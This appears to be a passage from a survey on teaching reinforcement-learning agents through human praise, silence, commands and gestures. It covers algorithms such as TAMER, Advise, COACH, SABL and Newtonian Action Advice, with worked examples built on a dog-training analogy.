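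*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method now common in training chat models, names TAMER as one of the first papers with a similar approach. TAMER works best if a given step always earns about the same feedback, but Knox and Stone doubted from the start that it would. They expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a learning method that could adapt to changing feedback, though they had not tested how much the feedback changes.

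### Counting right and wrong

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, discard the size of the praise and keep only its sign. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each response as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action just taken. It assumes that the teacher knows the right answer but that each label reaches the agent correctly only with probability C. If d is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

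C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

The formula starts from even odds that an action is right. With C at 0.8, a "right" label is four times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, so each "right" label multiplies the odds by four and each "wrong" label divides them by four. An action with two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones therefore has odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. With C at 0.5, a "right" label is equally likely after either kind of action, so the probability stays at one half.

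If only one action in each state can be optimal, a label on one action is also evidence about the others, so scolding the dog for going sideways makes it more likely that going forward is optimal. Advise gives each action a score of C^d × (1 − C)^(sum of the other actions' d values), then turns the scores into probabilities.

Advise then combines these probabilities with what the agent has learned from ordinary rewards by multiplying the two and rescaling, so nobody has to choose a reward value for praise. Suppose the dog's own experience gives going forward a 30% chance of being best and going sideways 70%, while the owner's labels give going forward 94%. The combined probability for going forward is about 87%.

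Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in tiny versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 meant performing the same as an agent with no teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, against 0.58 for the best of three methods that first turned the labels into numbers. When the teacher labelled only half the actions and got one label in five wrong, Advise was still ahead in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but behind in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

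The designer also has to guess C. When the true value was 0.8, an agent given a guess of 0.55 learned hardly faster than one with no teacher. A guess of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can leave an agent with a bad policy, especially if labels are rare.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues found that human teachers were better than a simulated one. They had 26 volunteers judge the moves in recorded Pac-Man games, then gave the labels to learning agents with C set to 0.7. On the harder of two boards, the agents averaged 354 points per game over 1,000 games without a teacher, 372 with the simulated teacher and 413 with the human labels. The simulated teacher followed one way of winning and marked every departure from it as wrong, including moves that would also have won, whereas the volunteers approved of several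 good strategies.

This is good evidence that ordinary people's labels are accurate enough for Advise. It doesn't show what happens when the learner changes in response to those labels, because the volunteers watched fixed recordings.

Advise's weak point is that it treats mistakes as independent. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again. An owner who wrongly believes that the flower bed is a short cut will praise the dog every time it goes that way. With C at 0.8, five such labels put the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the flower bed, although all five come from the same mistaken belief.

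### Praise that depends on the learner

TAMER and Advise both assume that the feedback for a step depends on the step and not on who takes it. Most parents, however, would praise a toddler for a scribble that they wouldn't praise from a ten-year-old.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested the assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks. Participants trained a cartoon dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A script controlled the dog for three walks. On the first two, some participants saw a bad dog that went straight through the green, others saw an "alright" dog that avoided the green but took a detour, and others saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

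The researchers compared the feedback people gave, on a slider from −50 to +50, for the first step of that third walk. The step was identical for everyone. People whose dog had been bad gave it an average of +9.8, those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles an action's advantage. If so, praise should fade to zero as a lesson sinks in. A mediocre step has a positive advantage for a dog that usually does worse and a negative one for a dog that usually does better. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore puts the teacher's feedback f where an actor-critic agent would use its own estimate of the advantage:

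θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of the action just taken, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for rare actions coming up less often. The teacher replaces the critic. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

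The experiment supports part of this, because it clearly shows that people judge a step in light of what the learner did before. But a dog that always takes the detour has an advantage of exactly zero for doing so again, and these dogs got the harshest average response. People seem to have been scolding them for their lack of progress. Praise also does not reliably fade to zero in practice, as Ho and colleagues' experiment showed with the dog that behaved perfectly for a week.

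Fading praise is a particular problem for TAMER. Suppose the dog has learned to expect +0.8 for going forward and +0.6 for going sideways. The owner, now used to good behaviour, gives only +0.2 for another step forward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for going forward drops to 0.5. This is below the prediction for going sideways, so the dog stops going forward, even though that was the right step and the owner praised it.

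MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They used TAMER to train it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, giving many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward, weaker than the earlier bursts, and it drove forward. COACH avoids this problem because any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

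COACH also handles delay differently. It shifts each response back by six steps, about 0.2 seconds, and keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions that lets one response affect all of them. The trainer's controller had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. An action's share in the record halved in about 0.45 seconds for the +1 and −1 buttons and in nearly four minutes for the +4 button, so the trainer could choose how far back the praise reached. In one case, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then pressed +4 once, which reinforced the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

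COACH learned all five behaviours the team tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three that didn't require combining earlier lessons. The comparison was not neutral, because the only trainer was a co-author of the paper and used the strategies that COACH was built to exploit.

COACH would have more trouble learning from an owner who praises out of kindness. Any positive number makes the last action more likely, so a mild "good dog" each time the dog wades into the flowers strengthens the habit, even if the owner praises going forward twice as warmly. Over many attempts, the warmer praise has the stronger effect on average, but if the dog rarely goes forward, the owner has few chances to give it.

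### What silence means

TAMER, Advise and COACH learn nothing from a teacher's silence, so they discard a lot of material. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, even though the game paused after each move to let them respond.

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) sorted trainers by which actions they responded to. They counted 93 who usually responded to both right and wrong actions, 125 who usually responded only to right ones, 6 who usually responded only to wrong ones and 3 who rarely responded at all. (These add up to 227, but the paper's two user studies had 169 participants, so the figures probably count training sessions.) Silence suggests that the action was wrong when the trainer is one of the 125, but it is a form of approval when the trainer is one of the 6.

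Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. After an action that looks right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₊, and after one that looks wrong, with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a right action, and

εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong one.

For a trainer who mostly scolds, with μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, silence has a probability of 0.74 after a right action and 0.26 after a wrong one, so each silence nearly triples the odds that the action was right. For a trainer who mostly praises, the two probabilities swap. If a trainer is equally likely to withhold praise and scolding, the probabilities are equal and silence carries no information. Praise and scolding count as they do in Advise, with C = 1 − ε. SABL then looks for the policy that makes the whole history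 of responses most likely.

The agent rarely knows a trainer's habits beforehand, so a second version, I-SABL, infers them from situations in which it is already fairly sure of the right action. Suppose the owner has made clear that going in at the doorstep is right, and usually says nothing when the dog does so. Silence then probably means approval at the other tiles too.

In the first user study, 126 people tried to train a cartoon dog to chase rats from a corn field. The rats came from 12 directions, one every two seconds, and the dog could run in four. SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions. Two learners that averaged the feedback as numbers, one ignoring silence and the other counting it as zero, did so in 17% and 19%. A second study, with 43 people from dog-training forums, compared the two strategy-aware versions. I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions and SABL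 in 23%. SABL did much worse than in the first study, so the percentages depend heavily on who is teaching.

In tests with simulated trainers, agents learned more slowly or failed when they assumed the wrong balance of praise and scolding. The agent had to work out which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted in a 15-by-15 grid. With a trainer who mostly scolded, a SABL agent that assumed this needed on average 51 steps and only 11 spoken responses. An agent that assumed equal amounts of praise and scolding needed 191 steps. One that assumed mostly praise failed in most runs, because it treated silence meant as approval as criticism.

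One weakness of the strategy-aware learner is that it assumes a trainer's habits stay the same throughout a session. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues had 30 people on Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a blue chair to the purple room. In about four-fifths of cases the trainers were mostly silent whatever the dog did, a pattern that Loftin and colleagues had found only three times. Peng and colleagues attribute the silence to this dog often behaving correctly without being told. Of the 30 trainers, 26 changed strategy at least once. In 90% of the switches from scolding mistakes to hardly responding, the dog had already carried out the command, so these trainers seem to have moved from teaching the dog to checking its behavior.

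Cederborg and colleagues tried to control what volunteers meant by silence by telling them how Pac-Man would interpret it. Half were told that it would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Agents learned best when they counted silence as approval, even with labels from the volunteers who had been told the opposite. The quality of the recorded play may explain this result, rather than silence naturally meaning approval. The play was fairly competent, and an agent that counted every recorded move as good also did better than one that counted every move as bad.

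### One dog, three responses

The four algorithms can reach different conclusions from the same few seconds of teaching. For example, a dog that has sulked at the gate all morning finally walks to the middle of the path and steps sideways into the flowers. The owner, glad that it is moving at all, says "good dog". The dog does the same thing on the next two walks. The owner says nothing on the second walk and "bad dog" on the third.

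To keep the sums short, the dog chooses only between going sideways and going forward, and starts with no preference. Praise counts as +1 and scolding as −1. The learning rate is 0.5 for TAMER and COACH, and the owner's judgement is right 80% of the time for Advise and SABL. SABL appears twice, once for an owner who mostly scolds and once for an owner who mostly praises, with the silence probabilities given above.

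| Learner and what it tracks | After praise | After silence | After scolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER: predicted feedback for going sideways | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Advise: probability that sideways is right | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| COACH: probability that the dog goes sideways | 62% | 62% | 53% |
| SABL, if the owner mostly scolds: probability that sideways is right | 80% | 92% | 74% |
| SABL, if the owner mostly praises: probability that sideways is right | 80% | 58% | 26% |

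TAMER now goes forward, for which it still predicts zero. The owner wants this, but TAMER does it only because it gives recent feedback more weight. If the same three responses had come in the opposite order, it would have predicted +0.25 for the flowers. In Advise, praise and scolding cancel out in any order, so the dog's choice depends on what it has learned from biscuits.

COACH still leans slightly towards the flowers. Its update gets smaller as an action becomes more probable, so the scolding takes away a little less than the praise added. A few more scoldings would fix this.

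The two SABL learners receive the same words but draw opposite conclusions, only because they interpret the silence in the middle differently. I-SABL, which has to infer the owner's habits, would stay at 50%, because the three responses fit an owner who mostly scolds and wants the dog in the flowers exactly as well as one who mostly praises and wants it on the path.

The owner's standards rose, but SABL cannot represent this change and treats either the praise or the scolding as a mistake.

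### Bigger networks and shifting standards

In 2018, Deep TAMER replaced TAMER's hand-made descriptions of the situation with a neural network that could learn from screen images. Deep COACH followed in 2019. Deep TAMER still used praise as a score for one step, as TAMER had, and Deep COACH still used it as an advantage, as COACH had.

A 2024 system called GUIDE moved back towards treating human feedback as reward. A person watches the agent and adjusts a continuous signal between −1 and 1, which GUIDE adds to the reward for finishing the task. A second network learns to predict the signal and supplies it when the person leaves. This move is odd given the earlier work on TAMER, Advise and COACH. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes that family's central contribution as recognising that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

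Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the recordings of 50 people who had trained GUIDE agents in three video games, for five or ten minutes per game. They found that when an agent did nearly the same thing at two moments at least 100 steps apart, the same person often scored the two moments very differently. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, with people rewarding exploration at first and later wanting results. That fits MacGlashan and colleagues' findings, but tiredness and inattention would also make the scores inconsistent, and the recordings don't distinguish between these causes.

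*Pref-GUIDE* addresses this by comparing scores only with others given at about the same time. It takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons of the form "this was better than that". Differences smaller than 5% of the full range count as ties. Suppose a trainer gives a clumsy search +0.6 in the first minute and +0.1 in the eighth. A network that predicts scores will learn a value somewhere in between. *Pref-GUIDE* instead compares each search only with what the agent did in the surrounding seconds, when the trainer's standard was roughly constant.

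Agents trained this way beat GUIDE in all three games when their trainers were the 15 who had scored best on cognitive tests. With all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game, a treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had the 50 trainers' models vote on each comparison. The agents that learned from the votes did best throughout, and in two games they beat agents that learned from a reward designed by experts.

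People who only compare two attempts can't say that both were bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, therefore return to absolute ratings, but have people rate whole attempts, for example as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). Their method, R4, draws one attempt from each class, adds up the reward its model predicts for each and ranks the totals. It then adjusts the model to reduce the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings. If three attempts rated 1, 2 and 0 are ranked 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

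Because only the order matters, the classes can change during training. Early on, when all the attempts are poor, R4 makes fine distinctions between them, then merges them into a single "low quality" class once better ones appear. In a study with human raters and two robot tasks, it did better than an earlier ratings-based method, although the participants varied a great deal. Kharyal and colleagues also prove that R4 finds every reward function consistent with the ratings and no others. The proof assumes that the rater has one fixed standard and never makes a mistake, but the Mechanical Turk experiment contradicts this assumption.

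*Pref-GUIDE* and R4 both handle changing standards better than TAMER does. But they turn the verdicts into a reward for the agent to maximise over the long run, so the agent can again collect reward by repeating a loop. Comparisons and rankings of equally long attempts also don't determine the reward's zero point, because adding the same constant to every predicted reward leaves the order unchanged. That constant can decide whether a dog would rather walk in circles or go in.

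### What "good" leaves out

All these methods lose the teacher's reason for the praise. Credit windows and fading traces assign praise by timing alone, so they can't account for the owner being pleased by the turn towards the house and having no opinion about the two steps before it. People also sometimes praise in anticipation of a good action, as Loftin and colleagues note from earlier research, and the methods then credit the praise to whatever the agent did before.

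Even when the agent links praise to the right moment, the praise doesn't show which part of its behaviour was good. The Tetris agent described each placement of a piece by a list of features. Suppose a piece completes a row but also buries a hole. If the trainer presses the praise key for the row, the agent gives credit to both, because the update changes the weight of every feature present. It can separate them only through further examples in which each occurs without the other.

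"No" is just as ambiguous. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists four things that feedback to an assistant may concern: a particular action, a wrong guess about the goal, a general preference, or the limits of the help a person wants. An agent that always responds to "no" by making its last action less likely will misunderstand all but the first.

Praise also can't reflect what the teacher doesn't know. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models worked on tasks for simulated users by day and trained at night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased them. A separate model judged each user's reaction, and, as in TAMER, silence provided no training signal. An early version mistook warm thanks after a failed attempt for full praise. A later version judged the reactions correctly in a customer-service test, but the customers couldn't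 see whether the system had done what they asked. They thanked it anyway, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures.

One way to recover the reason is to ask for it. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people compare pairs of routes taken by a simulated off-road robot and tick tags to explain their choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". From 350 such comparisons, a network learned to predict both the choice and the tags. A robot trained with this network's reward reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained without any human feedback. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tags rather than the choices alone. The designers also wrote the list of tags in advance, so a person who prefers a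 route because it avoids a neighbour's field can't record that reason.

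## Commands and pointing treated as information about the next action

Praise and criticism come after the action, so a dog has to step into the flowers before its owner can object. A teacher who knows the right next step can prevent the mistake by naming that step in advance. People are so keen to do this that they try it even when the control they are given can only send rewards.

### Rewards given in advance

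In the video game Sophie's Kitchen, players teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot can turn to a shelf, a table or an oven, and it can pick up objects, put them down and use one on another. It has to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs straight in the oven, end the attempt. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and the robot uses Q-learning.

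In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people play a version of the game in which they could only send rewards between −1 and +1. Players could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The instructions described the rewards as feedback and said that players couldn't tell Sophie what to do.

Even so, 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf. The robot had done nothing with it yet, so they could only have meant "use this next". Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object the robot had used. In interviews, many players said they had used object rewards to point out what the robot should use next. The 18 players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so as a group they were not unusually inexperienced.

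The program ignored which object the player had clicked on and credited every reward to the robot's last action. Suppose all action values are still zero and the robot has just put down the spoon. With the game's learning rate of 0.3, a reward of +1 for the bowl raises the value of putting down the spoon to 0.3 and leaves the values of actions on the bowl at zero. Many players noticed that object rewards "did not seem to be working" and stopped using them.

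Players also gave mostly positive rewards, about 70% on average, and most did so even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that some may have given up on criticism because the robot didn't react to it. They proposed that the robot respond to criticism by undoing its last action where it can, for example by putting down what it has just picked up, which would make "no" partly a command.

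In a follow-up experiment, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave players a separate way to point at objects. The robot now waited briefly before each action. If the player pointed at an object, such as the bowl, the robot chose only among actions involving it. Otherwise it chose as before. Pointing changed which actions the robot tried but not the reward, and the robot learned from the results in the usual way.

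The 11 players who could point needed an average of 14.6 attempts to train the robot, compared with 28.5 for the 17 who could not. Training with pointing also took fewer actions (368 versus 816) and had fewer failures (11.8 versus 18.9). Failures fell by a smaller proportion than attempts, so pointing did not reduce the number of failures per attempt. If every attempt ended in either a failure or a cake, players who could point stopped after about three cakes, and the others after about ten.

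Thomaz and Breazeal recruited the 11 players separately instead of assigning people to the two groups at random, so part of the difference may come from who took part. But pointing halved the number of attempts, and there is good reason to expect an improvement, because a robot with up to seven possible actions wastes fewer moves if someone rules out most of them.

### What "Forward!" can mean

Pointing in Sophie's Kitchen affects one action, but everyday commands often cover more. An owner who calls "Forward!" to a dog at the gate could mean any of these:

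- take one step forward now;
- keep going forward until I say something else;
- go forward whenever you are at a gate like this one;
- get to the house, whichever way you can.

The dog's first step is the same in all four cases, so the owner can't tell from it what the dog has understood. After that step, a dog that took the command in the narrowest sense goes back to choosing its own actions. If someone has blocked the path, only a dog that understood "Forward!" as a goal will look for a way round.

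An agent can carry out a command directly or use it to change the value it assigns to an action. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) describes some earlier systems that instead keep a separate model of the instructions and choose at each step whether to follow that model or their own policy.

An agent can follow "take one step now" by simply carrying it out, but a command that begins with "whenever" requires it to store a rule and recognise the situations the rule covers. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016) worked with spoken rules of this kind and pointed out that saying a few sentences takes less effort than demonstrating every situation or watching the agent to criticise it. Their program separated advice from warnings using sentiment analysis, a technique developed for sorting favourable reviews from unfavourable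 ones. In *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, Feigh and Krening (2018) give "jump to collect coins" as an example of advice and "don't fall into chasms" as an example of a warning.

A command that names a goal works more like a reward, because the agent has to find the actions itself. The virtual dog in Peng and colleagues' study received such commands, for example to move a blue chair to the purple room.

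### Advice that lasts for a few steps

In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) built an agent that keeps following each command for a while. They compare the command to a push that sends a child on roller skates rolling until friction stops her. The designer sets the friction by choosing how many steps each command lasts.

When the agent receives a spoken command, it stores the command for its current state and follows it immediately. It keeps following the command for the chosen number of steps, storing it for each state it passes through unless that state already has advice. After that, the agent follows stored advice in states that have it and uses its own reinforcement learning in all others. A new command replaces any advice stored for the state in which the agent receives it.

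In the garden with the straight path, a single "Forward!" at the gate takes the dog into the house if the command stays in effect for three steps. The dog also stores "forward" as the action for the gate, the middle of the path and the doorstep, so it needs no command on its next walk.

Krening and Feigh tested the method in Radiation World, a game in which the agent must find an injured person and take him to the exit while avoiding radiation. When each command lasted five steps, a simulated teacher got the agent through in 10 steps every time with only "down" and "right". This route passed close to the radiation and scored 102. A safer route took four commands and 12 steps, and scored 100.

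Krening and Feigh deliberately made their agent always put stored advice ahead of what it learned from reward, so it kept to the safer route although the other one scored higher. A teacher may feel ignored if the agent follows their route at first and later drops it for a slightly higher score. The agent should be free to abandon advice if the aim is only to speed up training, but not if the aim is for people to have the task done their way.

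When the simulated teacher gave advice on only 20% of steps, commands that lasted five steps helped at first but later led to worse results than commands that lasted one step. The agent sometimes reached a wall while still obeying an old command, stored that command for the square beside the wall, and repeatedly walked into the wall on later visits. Krening and Feigh argue that a person would soon notice and say something, whereas their simulated teacher gave advice at random.

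They then had 24 people each train two agents by voice. One agent used Newtonian Action Advice and responded to "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other used policy shaping and learned from spoken praise and criticism. The participants were not machine-learning experts. They included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran, according to an earlier version of the paper (Krening and Feigh, 2018).

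Participants rated the agent that took commands as significantly less frustrating (p = 0.0046). They also found it more intelligent, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input and better at doing the task as they intended. They gave the two agents about the same number of remarks, but the one that took commands needed less training time and earned more reward.

The experiment doesn't show which feature caused the difference, because the agents differed in several ways. One received information about its next action and the other about its last, and only the agent that took commands visibly obeyed immediately. One participant felt "powerless to direct future actions" when limited to criticism, particularly when the agent was about to go into the radiation. The game also favoured commands because it was simple enough that people usually knew the best route. Praise might be easier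 in a task where the teacher can recognise a good result but doesn't know how to get it.

### Learning what a gesture means

In Newtonian Action Advice, programmers specified in advance what "left" means to the agent. This is inconvenient for a teacher who prefers other signals, such as whistling or waving. Najar and colleagues built a robot that is programmed to treat a gesture as an instruction but has to learn which action it stands for.

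They assume that the teacher always uses the same gesture for the same action. All states in which the teacher makes a given gesture then have the same correct action, so whatever the robot learns in one of them also applies in the others. The robot stores a preference p(s, a) for each action in each state, as well as a preference p(i, a) for each action given each instruction signal i. After feedback f, which is +1 or −1, it updates both by the same amount:

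p(s, a) ← p(s, a) + βf

p(i, a) ← p(i, a) + βf

The learning rate β was 0.1 in the simulations. If the robot is learning from the task's own reward, it uses the actor-critic error δ in place of f.

Suppose an owner whistles to mean "forward" on each of the three tiles of the path. The dog happens to go forward each time, and the owner praises it. The preference for going forward is now 0.1 on each tile but 0.3 for the whistle, because all three praises counted toward the whistle and only one toward each tile. The program turns these preferences into probabilities and measures its confidence as the gap between the two most likely actions. With three actions to choose from, the gap is about 0.03 for a tile and 0.10 for the whistle, so the dog relies on the whistle. If the owner whistles on a tile the dog has never visited, the dog is already more likely to go forward than to take either of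 the other actions.

A whistle therefore also associates states with each other, since it marks all these tiles as places that require the same action. This can greatly reduce how much the robot has to learn. One version of the group's sorting task had 864 states, nine actions and nine gestures. Learning every state separately would require 864 × 9 = 7,776 preferences. With gestures, the robot learns 9 × 9 = 81 preferences for what the gestures mean and remembers one gesture for each of the 864 states, for a total of 945 items.

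In simulations where the teacher gave feedback after every action, 99% of robots learned to sort objects within 503 steps without gestures and within 103 steps with them. In a maze, gestures reduced the number of steps needed from 393 to 39. When the robot learned from the maze's own reward, it needed about 3,000 steps with gestures and 25,000 without.

A robot that learns from reward alone can learn the wrong meaning for a gesture. Suppose going north and going east lead to the goal equally quickly, and the teacher points east. If the robot happens to go north, it still does well and learns that pointing east means "north". With gestures on only half the squares, robots learning from reward alone took about 67,000 steps, which was worse than with no gestures. The problem disappeared in a maze with only one best action on each square. It also disappeared when the teacher gave feedback along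 with the gestures, because a teacher who wants the robot to go east can criticise it for going north.

Najar and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot that sorted plain and patterned objects. The teacher nodded or shook their head as feedback and used hand gestures as instructions. In the version with 864 states, average training time fell from 67 to 31 minutes, and the number of teaching signals fell by about half. The result matches the simulations, but the only teacher was the paper's first author, with four sessions for each method. A screen showed which gesture the robot had stored for the current state, so the teacher could see when another gesture was unnecessary.

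### Naming the action or explaining what is valuable

A teacher can tell an agent which action to take, or explain what makes an action good and leave the choice to the agent. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in a game about a mushroom guide and a tourist. An *instruction* names the mushroom to take, while a *description* gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2".

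A mushroom's reward is the value of its colour plus the value of its texture. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3 and a striped blue one −3. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, and the tourist, who is the learner, picks one mushroom per patch. The guide knows all the values but sees only the first patch and makes one remark. The *horizon*, H, is the number of patches the tourist visits while acting on that remark.

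The usefulness of a remark u to the tourist is

U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u).

U_present is the reward the tourist can expect in the patch the guide sees, and U_future is that expected reward averaged over all 84 possible patches. In the model, the guide usually chooses the remark with the highest U but sometimes chooses a slightly worse one.

The model begins with a tourist who takes every remark literally. After an instruction, the tourist takes the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the tourist assumes the unmentioned features are worth zero on average and nearly always picks the mushroom that looks best as a result.

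Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. The table gives the expected reward for three possible remarks.

| The guide's remark | First patch | Each later patch | Total for 2 patches | Total for 5 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
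| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The instruction is best for a tourist who visits only the first patch, since it leads to the best mushroom there. But only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and in the others the tourist has to guess. "Green is +2" is useless in the first patch, where nothing is green, but 64 of the 84 patches contain at least one green mushroom. A guide who can't foresee the later patches does better by mentioning something that will matter in most of them. A tourist who knew every value would average 1.75 per patch.

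The balance between instructions and descriptions also depends on the number of options. A single description often identifies the best mushroom in a patch of three, but this happens less often as the number of mushrooms grows. Adding mushrooms therefore makes instructions more useful when the horizon is short.

To test whether people make the same choice, Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants each advise 28 tourists visiting one, two or four patches. Participants chose their remarks from menus and didn't see how the tourists used them. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others. Most participants used both kinds of remark. The main text gives their number as 96, but the detailed breakdown lists 93, plus three who used only instructions and three who used only descriptions.

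This habit gives a learner extra information. Someone who gives an instruction is probably thinking about the present patch, while someone who gives a description is probably thinking further ahead. Sumers and colleagues therefore built a *pragmatic* listener, which asks what values and what horizon would have led the guide to make this remark:

L(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

Here w is a possible set of feature values, s is the patch the guide sees, and S is the probability that a guide with values w and horizon H would say u. P(H) and P(w) are the probabilities the listener gave each horizon and each set of values before the remark. If the guide says "take the spotted red one", the listener concludes that spots, redness or both are probably worth something, and can use this in patches with no spotted red mushroom.

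Given the participants' remarks, a literal listener would earn an average of 0.79 in each later patch, and the pragmatic listener would earn 0.94. A listener told the true horizon earned 0.93, so having to infer the horizon did not reduce the pragmatic listener's earnings. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned less, averaging 0.83 if they assumed one patch and 0.91 if they assumed four.

The improvement came entirely from instructions. The pragmatic listener earned about 0.42 more per patch than the literal one when given instructions, but about 0.07 less when given descriptions. The model assumes that a guide will exaggerate when it helps, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. The participants nearly always told the truth, so the pragmatic listener discounted accurate statements. In this experiment, it would have been better to interpret instructions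 pragmatically and descriptions literally.

Descriptions are easier to give in the experiment than in ordinary life, because participants could look up the exact value of every feature and the listener already knew what "spotted" meant. A dog owner may know that the dog should go forward without being able to say what flowers are worth compared with a biscuit. The tourist's choices also don't affect which mushrooms come next. In a task with several steps, an agent that knows what is valuable still has to plan how to get it.

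### Wrong, impossible and late commands

The harm a mistaken command does depends largely on how long the agent remembers it. Suppose a dog has fully learned the garden with the straight path. At the middle of the path, going forward has a value of 9 and going sideways into the flowers about 7.3. The owner, looking the wrong way, calls "Sideways!"

If the dog obeys once and forgets the command, it makes one detour through the flowers and then goes into the house. If the command raises the action value of going sideways to 12, experience corrects the mistake. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the value falls to about 9.6 after the first detour and 8.6 after the second, and the dog then goes forward again. With Newtonian Action Advice, the dog stores "sideways" for the middle of the path. It obeys again every time it comes back from the flowers, so it never reaches the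 house unless the owner gives a new command. The dog gets no reward from this loop, but its learning can't end the loop because stored advice takes precedence.

A robot that counts gestures can learn despite occasional mistakes. Najar and colleagues' robot remembers the gesture it has seen most often in each state. In simulation, when 30% of the gestures it perceived were wrong, it still learned the maze within 253 steps in 99% of runs, compared with 393 without gestures. When half were wrong, it took 1,756 steps, more than it needed without gestures. But these mistakes were random, and counting gestures, like counting labels in Advise, can't correct a mistake that the teacher makes every time.

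A command that is right when the teacher gives it can also be wrong later. In the mushroom experiment, 57% of instructions named a kind of mushroom that was not the best of all nine. For example, "Take the solid green one" is good advice in a patch without a spotted green mushroom. Sumers and colleagues let simulated listeners continue learning from the mushrooms they picked. The literal listener kept taking solid green mushrooms even after it had evidence that spotted green ones were better. Over 25 picks, it lost an average of 10.2 points compared with always choosing the best mushroom. The pragmatic listener lost 9.6, and a listener without advice lost 12.1.

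An agent that can't carry out a command needs another way to choose an action. The literal tourist picks at random when the named mushroom is missing, and the agent in Radiation World walks into the wall. Neither uses what the command reveals about the teacher's wishes. The pragmatic tourist can still look for a similar mushroom, which is why it gains so much from instructions in later patches.

Commands can also arrive late. An agent moving down a corridor may hear "right" one square after the turning. With Newtonian Action Advice, it tries to go right from the wrong square and stores the command for that square, so it repeats the mistake on later visits. Knox and Stone's TAMER deals with slow human reactions by dividing credit for praise among several earlier steps. Newtonian Action Advice has no such correction and relies on the teacher to replace the stored command.

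To test how delay affects people, Feigh and Krening had 24 participants train four versions of an agent in Radiation World. One version immediately obeyed each command for five steps, one obeyed for a single step, one obeyed only some of the time, and one waited two seconds before obeying for five steps. Participants found the first version the least frustrating and the delayed version the most frustrating.

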